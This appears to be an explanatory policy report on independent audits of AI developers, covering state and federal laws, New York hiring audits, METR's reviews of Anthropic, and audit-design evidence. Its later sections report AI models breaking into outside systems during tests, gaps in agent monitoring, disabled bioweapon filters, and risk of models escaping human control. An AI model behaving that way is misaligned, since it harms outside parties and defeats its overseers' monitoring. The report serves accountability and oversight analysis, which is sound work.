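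State officials may still be able to obtain some unredacted audit reports. The act exempts any that the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. If the attorney general sued a developer, a court could probably order the developer to hand over the report, which it must keep for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after. But officials would first need enough evidence to sue, and that evidence might be in the redacted passages. Legislators could fix this by requiring the auditor to send the full report to the state, which must already protect other confidential material it receives from developers.

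The attorney general can seek to fine a company for failing to have the audit done or for conduct the report describes, such as failing to follow a framework, but a critical report does not bring a penalty by itself. Since the fine for a first violation can't exceed $1 million, and an audit is likely to cost at least that, a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved. Bad publicity and the higher fine for a second violation are stronger reasons to comply.

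The public may have to wait for the first audit reports. The act specifies when a developer must start hiring auditors but not when the auditor must finish, and the 30 days for publication begin only when the developer receives the report. Anyone will be able to read the published reports, and DLA Piper notes that state disclosure rules can have national effects for this reason. For example, the vendor of a triage tool in Ohio could read an Illinois audit of the company whose model it uses.

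### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law requires anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) or undergo an audit. SB 813 includes an explicit provision to this effect, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, calls the laws "audit requirements", but their requirements apply only to the people who carry out audits.

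SB 813 creates a state designation, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedure for losing the designation. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is free of control by the companies it assesses. IVOs may charge market rates, but payment can't depend on the result. Grounds for suspension include misleading audit reports, poor records and weak cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an auditor with confidential files from several developers would be an attractive target for thieves.

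The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the models work, and each company has some reason to object if a rival proposes a standard that only the rival can meet. But the companies also share an interest in easy standards, so the safety experts will need enough influence to resist them.

Designated IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes to their funding or governance, but they don't have to report what they found at any company.

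AB 1405 covers a wider group. It requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether Larkfield follows its framework under SB 53 would probably count. A laboratory test of whether Heron can help with a cyberattack might not, unless it was part of such a review.

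An auditor registers by paying a fee and supplying information about its services, accreditations and methods. The state publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor. To be designated under SB 813, by contrast, an independent verification organization (IVO) must show the agency that it is competent.

Registered auditors must follow independence rules. They can't audit systems or controls that they substantially designed. They can't assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors can't look for a job with the company while they are working on its audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed this, so an auditor could apply to the company as soon as the audit is finished.

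Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead. This will make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market, but they will still need people who understand AI models.

The audit report goes to the company that paid for it. The report must explain the scope, the results, how to correct any deficiencies, and what the auditor could not assess. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years, which would help officials investigate the audit later. Members of the public can report misconduct by auditors, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

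### The incentive California removed

SB 813 originally offered developers a strong reason to submit to assessment. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. To win, the injured person would have needed evidence to overcome that presumption.

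Legislators dropped this, and under the final law an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm. A court can therefore give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one. This is fairer to victims, especially while nobody knows how reliable AI audits are, but it gives developers less reason to hire an IVO. Demand for IVOs will have to come from customers, insurers or another law. The Illinois law is the obvious candidate, because the developers it covers need auditors from 2028 and could choose ones that California has designated.

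Another abandoned version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written one set of standards for checking compliance with the law and a more demanding set based on emerging best practice. The final law gives the work to an existing agency, which saves the cost of a new body, but the agency will need to acquire expertise quickly to meet the 2028 deadline.

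Virginia's legislature considered a licensing system for IVOs in 2026 but settled for a study by the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Virginia will be able to see California's first attempts at writing criteria, but probably not any results from Illinois.

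### The federal draft of June 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed national rules in their June draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require audits, as Illinois does, and also require auditors to be licensed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the federal testing centre, CAISI, would license the auditors (IVOs) and could revoke a licence for a serious failure of independence, obsolete methods or breaking the rules.

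Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO within a year of the law's enactment and every six months after that. Even a developer with revenue just above the $500 million threshold would spend about 0.4% of it on two $1 million audits a year, so the supply of qualified auditors is likely to be a bigger problem than the price.

The IVO would check whether the developer had followed the law and its own framework, much as in Illinois. It would also judge whether the framework was adequate, meaning it reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. In the Larkfield example, a federal auditor could criticise the company for never promising to test whether Heron alters its logs. Judging adequacy makes the federal audit much more useful but also much harder, because experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. A developer could look for a lenient IVO.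 The Secretary of Commerce could limit this by setting minimum quality standards, and CAISI could order a further audit to check an earlier one.

CAISI could also order an audit after a critical safety incident or a major change to a model. An IVO might have to update its report if a model turned out to have unexpected abilities that cast doubt on an earlier conclusion. These provisions are meant to deal with audits going out of date, which can happen within weeks.

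The IVO would report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could opt to receive the reports too. It could refer violations to the federal attorney general and to participating states. Developers would have to show IVOs unredacted material, subject to reasonable security precautions. Federal officials would learn of unfavorable audit findings directly from the auditor, whereas Illinois officials will receive a copy that the developer has edited.

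### Should auditors be immune from lawsuits?

The draft would protect IVOs from claims for losses caused by an AI model they had audited. Some protection is arguably reasonable, because the draft defines catastrophic risk partly by very large property damage, and a small auditing firm could not pay for a disaster on that scale. Without protection, insurers might refuse to cover auditors, and the firms most worried about their reputations might stay out of the market.

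The prospect of being sued is one of the few things that make an auditor careful when its client wants a quick approval. Full immunity from lawsuits would leave only the risk of losing a licence or a reputation. The EU does nearly the opposite by requiring notified bodies to carry liability insurance. Congress could cap an auditor's liability, or protect only auditors that had followed recognised standards. Either rule would keep some of the incentive to be careful without exposing auditors to unlimited claims.

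The immunity would apply to the auditor. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the draft would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, so people harmed by a model could still sue its developer.

### What would happen to the state laws

The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years but keep some of what they contain. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national rules. The draft would also override California's law on training data disclosure and part of the state's law on marking AI-generated content. General laws on matters such as civil rights and privacy would remain.

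FPF doubts that it will be easy to separate rules on developing AI, which the draft would suspend, from rules on deploying it, since many laws contain both. A rule about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably remain in force, but one that required changes to a chatbot's training might not. California could argue that the draft wouldn't suspend its auditor laws, because they regulate auditors, who don't develop models. A developer might answer that auditing its safety process is part of regulating development.

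Illinois's act lets the state recognise federal rules that are substantially equivalent to its own, provided they include independent audits and incident reporting. A developer could then comply with Illinois law by following the federal rules, and breaking them would also break Illinois law. This provision might have little effect during the three-year suspension, but afterwards it could spare developers a second set of audits.

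### The bill introduced in July

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with four co-sponsors from both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill is drawn from one part of the June draft and would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* adds that the duties would vary with the developer's size and that the sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ by state.

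The six-month interval, the immunity for IVOs and the three-year suspension of state laws come from the June draft and may have changed in the FRONTIER Act, which is a revised text.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer had yet reached the House floor.

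### The White House accord

The federal government has meanwhile turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies joined an accord with the White House that contains four commitments and sets deadlines in December, including 31 December for hiring an external auditor. If the companies meet that deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

A company that misses the accord's deadline breaks no audit law and owes no fine, because the accord is not a statute. The government could still criticise the company publicly or take its conduct into account when buying AI products. A company that falsely told customers it had hired an independent auditor could face a deception claim under consumer protection law. A company that openly abandoned its promise would be much harder to pursue, because the deception claim would concern the false statement.

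The promise to hire an auditor is also easy to keep, because a company can meet the 31 December deadline with a contract that gives the auditor a narrow scope, little access and no right to publish. The terms of these contracts will therefore be a better guide to the accord's value than the number of companies that sign one in time.

### The audit rules compared

The table compares the laws and the June draft. It leaves out Virginia's study and the White House accord because neither creates legal rules for audits.

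| | EU notified bodies | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Federal draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is audited? | Developers of some biometric systems and of high-risk AI in regulated products | Large frontier developers | Companies that choose an audit or need one under another law | Large frontier developers |
| Against what? | The AI Act and, for products, the product's own safety law | Section 10 of the act, including the developer's own framework | State law, for audits covered by AB 1405 | The federal law, the developer's framework and whether that framework is adequate |
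| By whom? | A body approved by a member state, or a public supervisor for some biometric systems | An independent auditor with no licence | A registered auditor from 2029; state designation as an IVO is optional | An IVO licensed by CAISI |
| Who sees the result? | The developer; authorities learn of refusals | The developer sees it all; the state and public see a redacted copy | The audited company | CAISI, and state attorneys general that opt in |
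| What follows a bad result? | No certificate, so the developer can't lawfully sell the system | Publication, and a possible fine for the violations found | No automatic penalty; the audit can be evidence in court | Possible referral for fines or a court order |

Only the EU system makes a product's sale depend on the assessor's approval. This gives a notified body more power than an American auditor would have, and developers more reason to pressure it. Blocking a sale works best when an assessor can compare a finished product with fairly settled standards, as with a medical device. It would be harder to justify for a frontier model while auditors still disagree about how to test one.

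### Support and opposition

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California bills, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' finances. It argues that such firms stake their reputations on every audit, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving false accounts from the energy company Enron. The example supports the claim that bad audits can destroy an auditor, but Arthur Andersen approved the accounts despite that risk, so reputation is a poor substitute for supervision.

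Other advocates of regulation think the federal proposals are too weak. A safety group said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the July bill an improvement but asks for further amendments before Congress adopts it (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

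Some in the industry think the proposals go too far. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. Developers reasonably worry about giving confidential material to several auditors, any of which could leak it. The draft's security precautions reduce this risk, and replacing separate state audits with a single national one would reduce it further.

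Anthropic and OpenAI already accept some outside scrutiny on terms they set, through METR's work at Anthropic and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. That investigation did not cover whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew. A legal duty to accept scrutiny would be most valuable for questions like this, which companies have the least reason to allow.

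## Whether outside audits find what they should

Learning how often audits miss problems requires examining the same companies again and comparing the results, which few people have done for AI. New York City has the longest record, because employers there have needed bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. For frontier developers, the evidence is mainly reviews by the nonprofit evaluator METR. The best experiment on how to get honest reports from auditors tested the people who measure pollution from factories in India.

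### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's ratio is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

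The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.7 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although using it may break other discrimination laws. The audits also do not cover age or disability.

Few employers have published an audit. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an earlier industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies used software to track applicants. Not all of that software scores people, and not all of the companies hire in New York, so the true gap is smaller than these figures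 suggest, but probably still large.

### How employers decide that the law does not apply

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. An employer whose recruiters also read the CVs can decide, without telling the city or giving reasons, that the score is just one factor among several. Many employers could therefore use the CV-screening tool described earlier without an audit, although the same tool would be high-risk in the EU.

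When an employer has posted no audit, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has broken the law, has no tool to audit, or has decided that the law does not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Employers' freedom to opt out also makes the published results hard to interpret. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the impact ratios in the reports that Wright's team collected were above 0.8, which is favorable. But the worst results may be missing, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

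Missing data is another problem, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 150 of 500 men and 130 of 500 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.87. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 20 of them. If all 200 were women, the women's ratio would fall to 0.71. If all were men, the men would have the lower selection rate, with a ratio of 0.93. Gerchick and colleagues found that allowing for missing data could often bring a tool's ratio below 0.8.

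Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also leave auditors largely free to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can exclude data from certain periods as long as the summary discloses this. An employer could leave out a bad year, and few readers would realise how this had changed the ratios.

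The city keeps no public collection of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, so a reader who finds this year's figures may be unable to tell whether the tool has improved.

### A second look at 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforces Local Law 144. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. These instances are unproven, and a single company may account for more than one. Even if half of them were mistaken, the city would have missed most of the problems.

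The state's auditors called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints among the reasons. Complaints were unlikely to reveal much, because applicants who don't know that software screened them won't complain about it. The city has promised to adopt most of the state's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

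The comparison tested the city's officials, not the private auditors, so it doesn't show whether the bias audits were accurate. No public body has repeated a sample of those audits, which would be the obvious next step.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an auditor's conclusions can depend on access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

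In August Anthropic published a Risk Report that raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR in October, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

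The outside reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

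METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but its reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low because safeguards work, it may stay low when the next model arrives, but if it is low because the models are not capable enough, the conclusion becomes weaker with each better model.

By November METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk was low from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but it thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic conceded in the private version that it might plausibly have passed that factor overall,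 and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was accurate about that indicator but gave the impression of a comfortable margin, and only someone with the private version could have known that this was misleading.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions freely with the public, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much is missing.

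### Problems that came to light before the auditor arrived

Some of the value of an audit comes from preparing for it. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it realised that its search had missed some, including transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might not have done so without having to give METR its records.

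Outsiders missed another failure for longer. The August risk report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not been running on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported the number of conversations in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from that period were about sabotage and automated research, so this failure was outside their scope. An audit of the whole company is meant to catch this kind of failure.

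METR also reported in October that the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents had gaps.

These reviews show that outside evaluators can find weak arguments, counting errors and misleading summaries, but nobody has repeated their work, so how much they missed is unknown. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims an auditor could clearly confirm or disprove. She worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it.

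### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also learn from employees, who have to feel safe talking to them. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

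Korbak gave a different account, saying he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to a letter from the three researchers, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it for his work with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company did not give more specific reasons.

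The two accounts do not entirely conflict. An employee whose job is to talk to an auditor can still share something that a legitimate rule forbids, and a company can use such a rule to punish someone for being too frank. The public evidence does not show which of these happened, if either did.

The effect on later audits could be similar in both cases. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who don't know what they may tell an auditor will probably say less than the rules allow. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with the auditor on what staff may disclose before the work starts. It could also promise not to punish anyone who keeps to the agreement.

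### Who pays the auditor: a trial in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Ordinarily, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and published the results in 2013.

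Their trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

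The researchers also took their own measurements at factories in both groups to check the auditors' reports. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing them rather than measuring badly.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much emissions vary between factories). The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

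Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, where their income didn't depend on pleasing the factory and someone might check their work. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore can't explain the improvement.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Factories also had good reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could impose heavy penalties on the worst offenders, including closure. The same reports sent to an agency without such powers might have changed much less.

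### Arthur Andersen and the audit regulator

American accountants had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing its accounts and another $27 million for other services, so upsetting the client put both fees at risk. Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm never recovered.

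Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers auditors of listed companies, sets standards, inspects the auditors' work and can punish them. The act also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay for their own audits, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are being checked, now hires the auditor.

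The board's inspections regularly estimate how often auditors fall short, and AI auditing has no equivalent. The board concluded that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures don't mean that the accounts were wrong, and they probably overstate the problem, since inspectors choose many audits because they look risky. But they come from a mature profession with detailed standards and more than twenty years of inspections, so AI auditors are unlikely to be doing better.

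Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also urge companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund studies of audit quality, which could begin without a new law.

### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer match for frontier AI because it covers a few very large technology companies. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is not fully positive, the company has a month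 to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

The European Commission receives the complete report, but the company can remove confidential material from the public version. This is better than in Illinois, where state officials, like the public, will get the redacted version.

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, many of them written by large accounting firms. Some checks were straightforward, such as whether a platform gives users a way to complain. Judging whether a platform has done enough to reduce a risk to elections or to children's health is much harder, because there is no agreed measure of "enough". Most of the promises in frontier AI frameworks require the same kind of judgment.

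The Commission also investigates platforms itself, so researchers could compare its findings with the auditors' opinions of the same companies. If auditors regularly approved practices that the Commission later found illegal, that would be strong evidence that the audits are too lenient. The comparison would need some care, since the Commission sees evidence that auditors may not have had.

### Six clients and few auditors

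Central payment would be the easiest to apply to frontier AI. About six developers could each pay $1 million a year into a fund, which would buy each of them an audit at the second of the four assurance levels. A public body could run the fund and choose which auditors to pay. Developers would no longer control the auditor's fee, but they would still control access, which may matter more to evaluators who rely on voluntary cooperation.

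Random assignment is harder with so few auditors. Suppose only four organisations can competently audit a frontier developer, and two of them have ties to it. The draw would then be between the other two, and the developer could prepare for both. It would still help for a public body to choose the auditor, because the developer could not then pick the most lenient one.

Back-checks need some adjustment for AI audits. An engineer can repeat a smoke reading the same week, but no instrument measures whether a company's safety culture is adequate. A second team could repeat a sample of the first auditor's model tests, interview some of the same staff, and check whether the records support the conclusions. A regulator could also plant a few known faults, such as a switched-off filter in a test environment, to see whether the auditor finds them.

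The threat of losing work is weaker in a small market. Gujarat's regulator could drop a dishonest auditor and assign its factories to someone else. If only four firms audited frontier AI and a regulator disqualified one, the other three might not be able to take on its clients. Accounting has had this problem since Andersen's collapse left only four firms able to audit most of the largest companies. Training more auditors would therefore help make the threat of disqualification credible, as well as meet demand.

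Because the field is small, auditors and developers also know one another. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close social ties to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

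METR's reviews are evidence against the claim that outside evaluators are fully captured, since a fully captured evaluator would not call its client's report "far from adequate". But readers can't see criticisms that an evaluator softened or never made. Paying evaluators centrally would not help with this, because friendships don't depend on who pays, so rules on personal ties would help more.

### Can a bad audit be worse than none?

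The main objection to audits is that people may trust them too much. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law did not require. An applicant who believed those reports might have been less likely to question a rejection than if there had been no audit.

An invented example shows when this does harm. Suppose 20 of every 100 AI products have a serious flaw. An audit catches 50% of these flaws, and customers who carefully test a product themselves catch 60%. Assume the two methods catch flaws independently.

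| What happens | Flawed products that get through, per 100 |
|---|---|
| No audit, but customers test | 8 |
| Audit, and customers stop testing | 10 |
| Audit, and customers keep testing | 4 |

If customers keep testing, the audit halves the number of flawed products that get through. If they stop because they trust the audit, more get through than before. An audit that caught 80% of flaws would let only 4 of the 20 flawed products through, even if customers stopped testing. The danger is greatest when a weak audit replaces a better check. A weak audit has less to replace when customers could never have done the checking, as with a model's ability to help make weapons, but officials may still become less careful because of it.

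Supporters of audits reply that better rules can fix these problems. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) makes this case about the White House accord, in which six AI companies promised to hire outside auditors. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter accreditation rules could bring it business. She objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent review of auditors' work, and reports that state what the auditor left out.

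Her commercial interest is a reason to look closely at who would set the qualifications, since incumbents often favour rules that keep out competitors, but it doesn't make her wrong about the accord. Her example of an auditor judging controls it helped design is very similar to what Congress tried to prevent after Enron.

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that redesigning audits can fix them, because it changed the rules and measured the result. Most of the faults in New York's law also look fixable. The city could require employers to register every tool that scores applicants, explain any claim that the law doesn't cover a tool, and file their audits in a public collection. State inspectors have already found problems that an earlier review of the same companies missed.

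Better rules would help less with Cotra's problem. A regulator can repeat a pollution reading or recalculate an impact ratio, but it can't yet check an auditor's estimate of how likely a model is to escape human control. For now, frontier auditors could separate findings of fact from judgments of overall risk. They can say with some confidence whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its filters were on. They should give reasons for their judgment of the overall risk so that other experts can challenge it, though this will be difficult while the most informative evidence is redacted.
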